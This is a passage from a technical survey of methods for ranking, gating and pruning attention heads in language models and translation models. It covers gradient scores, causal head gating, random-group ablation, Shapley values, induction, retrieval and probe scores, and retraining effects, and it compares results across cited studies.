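$$S_h = \mathbb{E}_x\lVert \nabla_{W_Q^h} F \rVert \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\lVert \nabla_{W_K^h} F \rVert \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\lVert \nabla_{W_V^h} F \rVert$$

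$F$ is the norm of the model's logit vector, so ranking the heads requires no labels. Deciding when to stop pruning does require them, because the stopping point is where accuracy starts to fall sharply.

BERT, an older text-classification model, kept an accuracy of 90.1% with about a fifth of its heads, down from 96.8% with all of them. The method did better than removing heads at random or ranking them by how widely they spread their attention. Guo and Sheridan did not compare it with their own score computed only once, or with the score of Michel and colleagues, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from recomputation.

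The formula can underrate a head that always puts nearly all its attention on one token. Such a head has tiny query and key gradients, so its score is close to zero even if it copies something vital. In models with grouped-query attention, heads in a group also share their key and value matrices, so only the query gradient can distinguish them. Guo and Sheridan tested only the BERT family, which doesn't use grouped-query attention.

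Recomputation also loses the speed advantage of gradients. Ranking all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 texts this way takes about three times as much arithmetic as a full ablation sweep. Removing only the first 50 heads takes about a seventh as much arithmetic as the sweep.

### Causal head gating

The causal head gating of Nam and colleagues learns a gate $g_h$ between 0 and 1 for every head at the same time. For prompts $x$ with target texts $y$, the method minimises

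$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(g_h)$$

where $G$ is the full set of gates. The first term is the ordinary prediction loss. In the second, $\sigma^{-1}(g) = \ln\frac{g}{1-g}$ grows as a gate opens, and the method clips it so that the prediction loss stays dominant.

1. Fit the gates with $\lambda = 0$, which opens gates that help prediction and closes those that hurt it.
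2. Starting from that result, fit them again with a positive $\lambda$, which pushes gates towards 1. Call the result $G^+$.
3. Return to the result of step 1 and fit with a negative $\lambda$, which pushes gates towards 0. Call the result $G^-$.
4. Compare the two values for each head.

A single fit can't show whether a gate stays open because the task requires the head or because nothing pushes the gate shut. Fitting the gates under opposite pressures separates the two cases.

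| Class | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score | Expected effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | $G^-$ | Performance falls |
| Interfering | Low | Low | $1 - G^+$ | Performance rises |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | $G^+ (1 - G^-)$ | Little change |

A head with gates of 0.98 and 0.03, for example, has an irrelevance score of 0.95.

Nam and colleagues tested the method on four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using mathematics, commonsense and syntax tasks. Starting from $G^+$, they switched off heads in order of each score. Switching off facilitating heads lowered the probability of the target text, switching off irrelevant ones hardly changed it, and switching off interfering ones raised it until none of those were left. In mathematics, 52.6% of heads had a facilitation score of at least 0.5, compared with 27.4% for commonsense questions and 25.6% for syntax.

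The results behind those shares varied a lot between runs. The researchers repeated each fit with ten random seeds. The table shows how many heads of Llama-3.1-8B reached a facilitation score of 0.5.

| Task | In every run | In at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.3% | 75.0% |
| Commonsense | 18.7% | 60.3% |
| Syntax | 1.4% | 68.5% |

The model appears to contain several sets of heads that can each perform the task, and the seed influences which set the gates keep. A single run can therefore find a sufficient set, but it is weak evidence that any particular head is necessary. To look for necessary heads, a user can run several fits and keep the heads that score highly in all of them.

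The gates can also separate a model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt from its ability to follow written instructions. In a test on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the researchers trained gates to preserve the first and disrupt the second. On a held-out task, turning singular nouns into plurals, accuracy fell from 98% to 92% with examples and from 98% to 0% with instructions. Gates trained to do the reverse were less selective, reducing accuracy to 0% with examples but also to 21% with instructions.

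### What "no labels" means here

Causal head gating does not require annotated properties or the matched prompts used in patching, but it does require labels, because its target texts must contain the right answers.

A head that pushes the model towards option B counts as interfering when the target is A and as facilitating when the target is B, so an error in the answer key can reverse the head's class.

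The method needs no labels when it uses ordinary web text, but the gates then measure each head's importance for general text prediction. A user without correct answers could also use the model's own output as the target, which would favour heads that preserve its current behaviour, including its mistakes. The gradient score also needs labels whenever its loss compares the model's output with correct answers.

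### Masks that take the place of an instruction

In *Heads up! Large Language Models Can Perform Tasks Without Your Instruction*, Han, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used head selection to make a model perform a task without an instruction in the prompt. They masked certain heads and kept the rest. Masking heads outside the selected group sometimes also improved performance, much as removing interfering heads does.

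*AHAMask* (2025) applies the idea to language models that take sound as input. The method trains one parameter per head on examples of a task, without the instructions, and produces a mask of zeros and ones. These models have only a few thousand heads, so the mask is tiny compared with their 3 to 15 billion weights. Such a mask is evidence that a group of heads can produce the behaviour together. It doesn't rank the heads within the group, and other groups may work as well.

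### Removing random groups

Gradients and learned gates need a smooth measure of performance. Accuracy isn't smooth, because a tiny change to a head usually leaves every answer the same, so the gradient is zero. The random-group search of Bair and colleagues can use accuracy, because it only measures the accuracy after each removal and then applies the sparse regression described earlier.

The method relies on compressed sensing, a theory of how to recover a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most of the numbers are zero. If $k$ of $N$ heads matter and their effects add up, the number of measurements needed grows roughly as $k \log(N/k)$. For 5 of 1,024 heads, this expression is about 27, but the actual number of measurements also depends on a constant factor that the theory doesn't specify.

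If a program decides at random whether to remove each head in each trial, some heads are removed much more often than others. Bair and colleagues got better results by balancing the groups so that every head is removed about equally often. With 200 evaluations for each method, removing the heads found with balanced groups lowered the score on code by 16.0 points, compared with 9.4 points for those found with unbalanced groups.

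Bair and colleagues also compared the balanced groups with the two kinds of sweep on skills other than mathematics. The groups took 100 or 200 evaluations, while greedy search, their name for the successive sweeps, again took 5,120. The table shows how many points Llama-3.1-8B's performance changed when they removed the five heads each search found.

| Skill | Greedy search | Single sweep | Random groups, same comparison | Random groups, average of three runs |
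|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | −20.0 | −17.0 | −16.0 | −11.7 |
| Swearing | −87.5 | −59.9 | −85.4 | −80.0 |
| Rhyming | −59.3 | −43.4 | −34.5 | −18.3 |

For swearing, the random groups nearly matched greedy search with a small fraction of the computation. For rhyming, they did much worse, and the average run found less than a third of the effect. As in the mathematics results, the direct comparison shows the method's better results.

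The estimates are unstable because each trial removes only about 20 of the 1,024 heads. Each head is therefore missing in only about two of 100 trials, and its estimate depends heavily on which other heads are missing with it. More trials help. On GSM8K, going from 100 to 300 trials increased the average drop from 40.6 to 52.4 points.

The method misses heads that can substitute for each other. By the same calculation, 100 trials have only about a 4% chance of ever removing a given pair together, and the regression has no term for pairs anyway. ProxySPEX, a related method, estimates interactions between heads. In one comparison, it used 500 evaluations on just 96 heads and found a set worth 41.9 points, while 300 random-group evaluations over all 1,024 heads found a set worth 41.1.

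### Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from game theory, are a way to divide a joint result fairly among the players who produced it. *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) treats heads as the players. Start with all heads switched off, switch them on in a random order, and record how much performance changes when head $h$ joins. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all orders:

$$\varphi_h = \mathbb{E}_{\text{orders}}\big[ V(A \cup \{h\}) - V(A) \big]$$

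$A$ is the set of heads already on, and $V$ is performance compared with the model without any heads.

This gives credit to heads that can substitute for each other. In the invented example of four heads, removing C or D alone lowered accuracy by 1 point, while removing both lowered it by 29. With all other heads left on, whichever of the two is added first raises accuracy by 28 points, and the other raises it by 1. Averaging over the two orders gives each head 14.5 points, whereas single ablation gives each of them 1.

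*Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) lists two other advantages: the measure doesn't have to be differentiable, and the sign of the score distinguishes helpful from harmful heads. The drawback is the amount of computation, since one random order through 1,024 heads takes about as many evaluations as a full sweep and gives only one sample per head. Many of those evaluations also test a model with most of its heads missing, which may produce only nonsense.

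Approximations reduce the computation needed. If interactions never involve more than two heads, a head's Shapley value is its effect alone plus half of each of its interactions with other heads. Even with this simplification, TinyLlama's 704 heads form 247,456 pairs. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) used a pairwise approximation for these heads on 500 GSM8K problems and found the highest scores mostly in layers 8 to 16 of 22.

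### Costs, requirements and assumptions

The compute figures below are for a model with 1,024 heads and 100 examples or prompt pairs. For comparison, a full ablation sweep takes 102,500 forward passes when each run of an example needs only one.

| Method | Cost | Needs | Assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient score | 100 forward and 100 backward passes | A differentiable loss, with answers if the loss uses them | The loss is nearly linear between the intact and the ablated head |
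| Attribution patching | 200 forward and 100 backward passes, plus direct checks of the top heads | Matched prompts and a differentiable measure | The measure is nearly linear between the two head outputs |
| Greedy-Gnorm | 100 forward and 100 backward passes per removed head | Unlabelled text for the ranking, labels for the stopping point | Small weight gradients mean that a head is dispensable |
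| Causal head gating | Three training runs over the gates, repeated for several seeds | Target texts that contain the right answers | The fits find good gates, and heads that matter recur across seeds |
| Learned head masks | A training run per task | Examples of the task with the desired outputs | One fixed set of heads suits the whole task |
| Random groups with sparse regression | 100–300 evaluations, or 10,000–30,000 answers | Any performance measure, usually with an answer key | Few heads matter, and their effects roughly add up |
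| Shapley values | About 1,024 evaluations, or 102,400 answers, per random order | Any performance measure, usually with an answer key | Performance with many heads missing is informative, and the sample of orders is large enough |

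## Finding heads by their attention patterns or with probes

A researcher can also score heads using the attention weights and outputs that every forward pass produces. This takes far less computation than ablating heads one by one, but it doesn't measure what the model loses when a head is removed.

### The induction score

When a phrase appears a second time in a text, the words that followed it the first time are likely to follow it again. Induction heads detect such repetitions. In the text "A B … A", an induction head at the second A attends to B, the token after the first A, and makes B more likely as the next token.

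Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, measure this on a sequence of 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 tokens again. Because the tokens are random, the model can't guess the next one from its knowledge of language. With $a^h_{ij}$ for the attention weight of head $h$ from position $i$ to position $j$, the induction score is

$$S_{\text{ind}}(h) = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} a^h_{50+i,\;i+1}$$

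A perfect induction head scores 1, while a head that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens so far scores about 0.014. Yin and Steinhardt average the score over 1,000 sequences. A program can generate the sequences, so computing the score requires no labels.

Xu instead divides the attention on the target token by the amount it would get if the head spread its attention evenly. Xu assigns the head to the class if this ratio is at least 30, and considers it for ablation if the ratio is at least 50. Xu calculates the same ratio for other patterns, such as attention to the previous token. In models of around a billion parameters, at least 70% of heads attend most strongly to the first token, which is often an attention sink that receives a lot of attention but contributes little information. Classifying each head by its strongest pattern would therefore hide many heads that also have a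 clear induction pattern, so Xu checks all heads for the one pattern of interest.

### The retrieval score

*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) introduced a score for heads that copy facts from a long text. It uses a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a program hides a short sentence, the needle, in irrelevant text and asks a question that the needle answers. As *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) spells out, a head copies a token if its largest attention weight falls on a token of the needle and the model writes that same token next. If $k$ is the set of needle tokens and $g_h$ the set of tokens that head $h$ copies, the retrieval score is

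$$S_{\text{ret}}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

averaged over many tests. A head that copies 6 of the 10 tokens in a needle scores 0.6. Nobody has to label anything, because the program that hides the needle knows the answer.

When the researchers masked the top retrieval heads in a long-context version of Llama 2 7B, the model did much worse on the needle test and made up answers. Masking other heads at random had no effect. The heads with the highest scores therefore matter, at least for the test used to define the score.

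The score misses heads that find a relevant passage without copying it word for word, for example when the model paraphrases. Because only the largest weight counts, a head that puts 30% of its attention on the right token and 31% on an attention sink gets no credit.

### Attention from the question to the relevant documents

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, dropped the requirement that a head copy anything. They measure how much attention the tokens of a question $q$ pay to a document $d$:

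$$s_h(d) = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{i \in q}\sum_{j \in d} a^h_{ij}$$

The query-focused score of a head is the sum of $s_h(d)$ over the relevant documents, averaged over questions. Computing it requires labels for which documents are relevant to each question, but not the answers. The researchers used 70 labelled questions for one set of experiments and 128 for another.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the 32 heads with the highest query-focused scores and the 32 with the highest retrieval scores have only 8 in common. The retrieval heads were found using the needle test itself, and the query-focused heads using questions about chat histories. Yet removing the query-focused heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely, while removing the retrieval heads did much less damage.

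The main application is re-ranking. A simple search engine finds candidate passages, and a language model then sorts them by relevance. The model reads all the passages followed by the question, and each passage's score is the average of $s_h(d)$ over the selected heads. The researchers then subtract the score the passage gets when the question is "N/A", which corrects for passages that attract attention whatever the question.

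The table shows results on BEIR, a collection of search tasks, with the passages in random order. The measure, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant passages are nearer the top of the first ten results.

| Heads used | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 random heads | 37.5 | 19.9 |
| All heads | 42.8 | 22.6 |
| 16 with the highest retrieval scores | 43.4 | 27.4 |
| 16 with the highest query-focused scores | 47.5 | 31.9 |

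Most of the gain over the retrieval score comes from the formula rather than the more realistic questions. When Zhang and colleagues applied the query-focused formula to needle tests, the heads it selected reached 46.8 in Llama and 30.9 in Qwen.

With the passages in the search engine's order, ranking them using the selected heads of Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.7, compared with 46.3 when the model wrote out a ranking in several rounds. With the 70-billion-parameter version, the written ranking scored higher (51.9 compared with 50.1) but took more than 200 rounds of text generation.

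### Subtracting credit for distractors

A head that attends strongly to every passage gets a high query-focused score even though it can't tell good passages from bad ones. Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, therefore compare the relevant document $d^+$ with a set of irrelevant ones, $D^-$:

$$S_{\text{con}}(h) = \frac{\exp\left(s_h(d^+)/t\right)}{\exp\left(s_h(d^+)/t\right) + \sum_{d \in D^-}\exp\left(s_h(d)/t\right)}$$

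Suppose head A gives 0.30 of its attention to the relevant document and 0.28 to a distractor, while head B gives 0.10 and 0.01. The query-focused score ranks A above B. With $t = 0.1$, the contrastive score is 0.55 for A and 0.71 for B.

The temperature $t$ sets how much the size of the lead matters. Tran and colleagues used separate labelled questions to choose 0.1 for two models and 0.001 for two others. At 0.001, a lead of 0.01 over every distractor brings the score close to 1, so the average over questions is roughly the share of questions where the head ranks the relevant document first.

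The method used 1,000 questions, each with one passage marked as relevant and 49 distractors. The distractors needed no human labels. A search model found passages similar to the question, and the researchers discarded any that matched the question better than the relevant passage did, since these might also be relevant.

Tran and colleagues used each score to select eight heads, using the same questions, and then used those heads to re-rank a search model's top 40 results on 15 BEIR tasks. Without re-ranking, the search model's results scored 49.1.

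| Model | All heads | Query-focused heads | Contrastive heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 47.9 | 48.9 | 50.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.2 | 51.3 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 49.2 | 48.6 | 52.4 |
| Granite-3.2-8B | 49.1 | 50.0 | 51.0 |

Contrastive heads consistently beat query-focused heads on average, but often by a small margin. The gap is largest on Quora, where the task is to find duplicates of a question among many similar ones. In Qwen3-4B, contrastive heads scored 81.2 on Quora and query-focused heads scored 61.0. But the search model's original order scored 86.7, better than any of the attention methods, and in Granite, using all heads worked better than using only the contrastive ones.

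The form of the comparison also matters. Ranking heads by the ratio of the two attention values worked almost as well as the contrastive score in Mistral, but it reduced the average in Qwen to 18.0 because a head that puts almost no attention on the distractors gets a very large ratio. Ranking by the simple difference scored 2.3 to 2.6 points below the contrastive score.

### One probe per head

Attention weights show which tokens a head attends to, but not what information it takes from them. A probe tests for that information in the head's output. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) used probes to find heads whose outputs distinguish true from false answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions.

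1. Pair every question with each of its true and false answers, which gives 5,918 labelled pairs.
2. Run the model on each pair and record the output $r_h$ of every head at the last token.
3. For each head, train a linear classifier on 80% of the pairs:

$$p_h(\text{true}) = \sigma\left(\theta_h^\top r_h\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

4. Rank the heads by the accuracy of their classifiers on the other 20%.

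In LLaMA-7B, the best head reached 83.3% accuracy, while many heads in every layer did no better than chance. Li and colleagues put chance at 50%, but the dataset has more false answers than true ones, so a classifier that always answers "false" would reach about 56%, which is still far below the best head.

The researchers then steered the top $K$ heads at every step:

$$r_h \leftarrow r_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h$$

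where $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along the direction $\theta_h$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. They tuned $K$ and $\alpha$ by experiment. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the share of truthful answers rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. This doesn't show that the most readable heads are the best ones to steer, and in the mathematics tests of Dutta and colleagues they were not.

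A probe's accuracy on one dataset is also a poor guide to its accuracy on others. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on the outputs of selected heads in Llama 2 7B, using TruthfulQA as the training data. The probe was right 82% of the time on new TruthfulQA examples but only 54% on eight other datasets. Asking the model whether the answer was correct worked 63% of the time on those eight. Training on more than 40 datasets raised the probe's accuracy on unfamiliar tasks to about 70%. For that version, Liu and colleagues chose the one or two best heads for each dataset and combined their outputs, instead of using a single ranking.

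### When nearly every head holds the information

Information can be spread so widely across heads that ranking them means little, although Li and colleagues found a few that stood out. Mitra, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations*, tested this in a robot-control model with 144 heads. They averaged each head's outputs over examples of a target task and over examples of other tasks. For a new example, each head's output counted as a vote for the group with the closer average, and the majority vote determined the classification. The accuracies below measure how well the heads recognised the task, not how well the robot performed it. The last column is calculated from the average voting margins.

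| Heads that vote | Accuracy of the majority | Average share of correct votes |
|---|---|---|
| Best 20 | 86.75% | 73% |
| 20 random heads | 82.5% | 67% |
| Worst 20 | 81.25% | 66% |
| All 144 | 83.5% | 66% |

The heads ranked worst voted correctly about as often as the average head, so the lower part of the ranking was almost useless for predicting accuracy on new examples. Voting also makes weak heads look strong, since 20 heads that are each right about two-thirds of the time give a majority vote that is right 81% of the time. Before trusting a set of heads with high probe accuracy, a researcher should test a random set of the same size.

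Mitra and colleagues rejected this way of choosing heads. Instead, they looked for heads whose outputs were similar in situations that call for similar movements, and fine-tuned the best 20. The robot then put a marker into a mug in 72.5% of trials, compared with 45% when they fine-tuned all 144 heads with the same method. This comparison doesn't show whether these 20 heads were better than 20 random ones.

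### Induction heads and function-vector heads

The longest-running test of whether attention patterns identify the heads that cause a behavior concerns in-context learning, a model's ability to infer a task from examples in the prompt. Given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", a model should continue with "slow". Olsson and colleagues (2022) attributed this ability to induction heads. Later studies found another group, function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task. Adding up these heads' average outputs for a task and inserting the sum into the model can make it perform the task without useful examples.

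To find function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt average a head's output over normal prompts for a task and call the result $\bar r_h$. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows what the task is, and replace the head's output with $\bar r_h$. The score is the resulting increase in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

$$S_{\text{FV}}(h) = P\left(y \mid \tilde p;\; r_h = \bar r_h\right) - P\left(y \mid \tilde p\right)$$

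where $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt. This is a form of denoising, so the score already measures a causal effect, and it requires the correct answers.

The researchers compared the two kinds of heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They computed the function-vector scores on 26 tasks and tested the effect of ablation on 19 others, although at least four of the 19 were variations of known tasks. Each test prompt contained ten examples. They ablated between 1% and 20% of all heads by replacing each head's output with its mean, and ablated random heads as a control.

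A head's induction score and function-vector score are correlated, which complicates the initial result that removing induction heads seemed to hurt in-context learning, though less than removing function-vector heads. The top 2% of heads by one score did not overlap with the top 2% by the other in seven of the models and overlapped by 5–15% in the rest, but a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads. A list of induction heads therefore includes some that also carry function vectors, and more of them as the list gets longer.

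Yin and Steinhardt separated the effects of the two kinds of heads by skipping the top 2% of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads did about as much damage as removing random heads. Removing the remaining function-vector heads still did considerable damage. The results were similar when they replaced the removed heads' outputs with zeros or another head's output instead of the mean.

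The earlier work also measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with at least 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads did. The induction score therefore identifies heads with a causal role, but not in learning a task from examples. The comparison also somewhat favours function-vector heads, because their score comes from an intervention on similar tasks, while the induction score comes from random tokens.

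### Training a model to show the pattern

In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tried to create more induction heads. They trained models of three sizes on ordinary text, either alone or mixed with short, repeating sequences of random tokens, and used the same amount of computation for all models of the same size. In the two smaller sizes, the added sequences made induction heads appear in earlier layers and slightly increased their number, but did not improve in-context learning.

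The researchers then removed the heads with the highest induction scores, one per layer, and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of randomly chosen heads. The table shows the relative change in accuracy on tasks that the model has to infer from examples.

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary text: induction heads removed | Ordinary text: random heads removed | With repeated sequences: induction heads removed | With repeated sequences: random heads removed |
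|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Sabry and Belz conclude that models trained on ordinary text depend more on their induction heads, even where the models trained with repeated sequences show the pattern earlier and in more heads. The evidence is weaker than the first column suggests. At 0.5 billion parameters, the gap between removing induction heads and removing random ones is 10.4 points for ordinary text and 14.1 points with repeated sequences, so by this measure the model trained with repeated sequences depends more on its induction heads. At 0.13 billion, removing random heads improved accuracy by 17%, which suggests that the results are very noisy. At 1 billion, the model trained on ordinary text also had the higher induction scores, so the pattern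 and the causal effect agree.

These induction heads also mattered more than random ones at 1 billion parameters, whereas Yin and Steinhardt found little difference between the two in slightly larger models. A likely reason for the discrepancy is that Sabry and Belz selected heads by induction score alone, so some of these heads may also carry function vectors.

### Heads that patterns miss

The same task can depend on different attention patterns in different models. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) tested four candidate patterns on the task of choosing the right name, as in the example of Mary, John and the apple, by removing the heads with each pattern. In Pythia, the most important pattern was attention to the previous token. In OLMoE, it was attention to the name that the model should copy, and in OLMo, it was the pattern of heads that steer later heads away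 from the repeated name. With three more tasks added, no two of the 12 combinations of task and model had the same leading pattern with the same effect size. Searching one model for a pattern known from another may therefore find heads that play only a minor role.

Some important heads have no distinctive pattern. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, and found an important head in layer 30 through ablation. That head looked unremarkable on six measures, including how widely it spreads its attention and how large its output is.

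Other observed properties can be even weaker evidence of a head's causal effect. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* scored heads by how closely their outputs resemble human brain responses. Higher-scoring heads did not have larger patching effects, and removing them did far less damage than removing function-vector heads.

### When to follow up with ablation

Observation is enough if the application reads the heads directly, as in re-ranking or detecting false statements. For re-ranking, Tran and colleagues deleted the last half of the layers in Mistral and Llama with almost no loss in quality, which reduced memory use by about 40% and computing time by about 20%. Both applications still need testing on new data, preferably from a different source, as the drop from 82% to 54% shows.

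Pruning heads or explaining a behaviour requires intervening on them, and steering should be judged by whether it improves held-out results. Attention patterns can still narrow the search. In five models, Xu found that keeping only heads with at least twice the attention expected by chance left 21–38% of them for closer study, without losing any with a ratio of 10 or more. The next step is to remove the candidates together and compare the damage with that from removing the same number of other heads in the same layers.

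Removing one candidate at a time can miss heads that share a task, such as the four that retrieve the code word in Xu's small model. These heads gave the code word 42 to 95 times as much attention as the average other token, while the other heads in that layer gave it at most 18 times as much. But removing one of the four lowered accuracy by only 1 to 25 points.

Attention patterns can also help interpret an ablation result. When Huang looked for the heads that GPT-2 small needs for copying repeated words, four of the top five were in the first two layers. Removing them did much more damage than removing random heads, but it wasn't clear that the damage was specific to copying. When their extra effect on copying over arithmetic was compared with that of random sets, the p-value was 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger repeat. Such heads may support many tasks, and an induction score would show whether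 any of them attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one.

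## Head pruning in translation models and BERT

In 2019, two research groups independently found that trained transformers can do without many of their attention heads. Both studied translation models of the original transformer design, in which an encoder reads the source sentence and a decoder writes the translation. These models have three kinds of attention: encoder self-attention links the words of the source sentence, decoder self-attention links the words of the translation so far, and encoder–decoder attention lets the decoder use the encoder's output. One group pruned heads without changing the remaining weights, while the other continued to train the model as it pruned.

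### Pruning without retraining

Michel and colleagues used a published English–French model with six layers of 16 heads for each of its three kinds of attention, or 288 heads in total. They also fine-tuned BERT, which has 144 heads, on MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

They began by replacing one head's output at a time with zeros. They measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches human ones. The intact model scored 36.05. Only 8 of the 96 encoder self-attention heads changed the score by a statistically significant amount when removed individually, and for four of those eight the score rose. The most harmful removal lowered the score by 0.53 points.

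Next they reduced one layer at a time to its best single head. The score fell little for most layers, but it fell by 13.56 points for the last encoder–decoder layer. For these figures, the best head was chosen on the same test set used to measure the loss. When the researchers chose the head on one test set and measured the effect on another, the translation model's score fell significantly for half of its 18 attention layers, and by 18.89 points for the last encoder–decoder layer. BERT's score did not change significantly, whichever layer was reduced.

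This test kept all the heads in the other layers, so it doesn't show that a model can run on one head per layer. Michel and colleagues then removed heads across the whole model, 10% at a time, starting with those with the lowest gradient scores. The translation model could lose up to 20% of its heads and BERT up to 40% without noticeable damage, after which performance fell sharply. On three other tasks, BERT could lose 50–60%.

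Encoder–decoder attention was the most sensitive to pruning. Removing more than 60% of its heads ruined the translations. With only 20% of the heads left in either kind of self-attention, the model still scored around 30 BLEU, which is usable but about 6 points below the intact model.

The surplus of heads develops during training. In a smaller German–English model, the researchers repeated the pruning after each epoch (one pass through the training data). After one or two epochs, quality fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, which suggests that most heads mattered about equally. From the tenth epoch on, the model could lose up to 40% of its heads and keep 85–90% of its BLEU score.

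### Pruning while training continues

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, concentrated on the encoder of a translation model with six layers of eight heads. They first ranked its 48 heads by layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the score of the model's top prediction back through the network and divides it among the heads. A few heads dominated each layer, and many of these had a recognisable role:

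- **Positional heads** put their largest attention weight on the previous token, or on the next one, at least 90% of the time.
- **Syntactic heads** connect words in a grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object. They had to beat a guess based on the most common distance between the two words by at least 10%. In one English–Russian model, the best head found a verb's object 78% of the time, compared with 41% for the guess.
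- **A rare-word head** in the first layer attends to the least frequent tokens. In a model trained on film subtitles, it picked out the rarest token in 66% of sentences that contained a reasonably uncommon one.

To find out whether the other heads were necessary, Voita and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_h$ and charged the model for every open gate. A count of open gates jumps from one whole number to the next, so it has no useful gradient. They therefore made each gate random during training and penalised the expected number of open gates, which changes smoothly:

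$$L(\theta, \phi) = L_{\text{translation}}(\theta, \phi) + \lambda \sum_h \big(1 - P(g_h = 0 \mid \phi_h)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\phi_h$ controls how likely gate $h$ is to close, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per open head. If three gates have a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of being open, the total penalty is $1.5\lambda$. By the end of training, nearly every gate was either almost always open or almost always closed, so the researchers could delete the closed heads. A higher $\lambda$ left fewer heads.

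Voita and colleagues started from a fully trained model and kept training the encoder along with a gate for each head. They froze the decoder so that it could not compensate for the pruned heads. Causal head gating also learns a number for every head, but it freezes the whole model.

Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU by only 0.15 on a standard English–Russian dataset, and removing 44 lowered it by 0.25 on the subtitles. The well-known figure of 38 out of 48 applies to encoder self-attention, in a model whose remaining encoder weights had time to adapt.

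The specialised heads were pruned last. The subtitle model still had heads for every role when 17 heads were left. After further pruning, some positional heads also began to track grammatical relations.

Voita and colleagues then put gates on all 144 heads and could remove more than half of them with a loss of at most 0.25 BLEU. The method removed encoder self-attention heads first and was most likely to keep encoder–decoder heads, which agrees with what Michel and colleagues found about sensitivity to pruning.

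### What retraining changes

Suppose two heads each add 2 to the score gap in favour of the right answer, and the rest of the model contributes −3. The gap is 1, so the model answers correctly. Removing either head lowers the gap to −1 and makes the answer wrong, but further training can double the remaining head's output and bring the gap back to 1. Although both heads carry information about the answer, either one can be removed without causing an error if the model is then retrained.

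Pruning a head without retraining tests how much the current model relies on it. If the model is retrained after pruning, the experiment tests whether a smaller model can learn the task starting from the existing weights. Retraining usually allows far more pruning, but the result is weaker evidence about what the original heads did.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021), in *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads*, compared the two approaches. The user sets the number of heads to keep, and their method learns a weight for each head that determines its chance of selection. When they trained these weights together with the model, BERT still reached about 80% accuracy on MultiNLI with more than 90% of its heads removed. They conclude that Michel and colleagues' procedure greatly underestimates how many heads can be removed. Retraining explains only part of the difference, since a version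 that left the model's weights unchanged also did better than the gradient score.

### Pruning heads at random

If retraining can recover so much of the lost performance, the choice of heads may hardly matter. Budhraja, Pande and colleagues tested this in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads* (2020). They removed heads at random, trained the models further (30 epochs for translation, 10 for BERT), and averaged each result over three random draws. Translation models with 144 heads lost at most 0.15 BLEU after 60% of the heads were removed. Across four tasks, BERT lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on average with half its heads removed, and about 7 points with 90% removed.

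Budhraja and colleagues also tested whether a head's location helps in choosing which heads to prune. Voita and colleagues had found that the most important heads tend to be in the lower layers for self-attention and in the higher layers for encoder–decoder attention. Budhraja and colleagues either kept more heads in those layers or removed more from them. With 75% of heads pruned, the English–Russian model scored 28.48 when more heads were kept in those layers and 28.35 when more were removed. With 40% pruned, it scored 29.17 when more were kept and 29.57 when more were removed. Protecting one kind of attention didn't help consistently either.

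The location of the pruned heads did matter in BERT. In 14 of 16 comparisons, removing all heads from the middle layers did more damage than removing them from the same number of top and bottom layers. Removing all heads from alternate layers also tended to do less damage than removing them from six adjacent layers.

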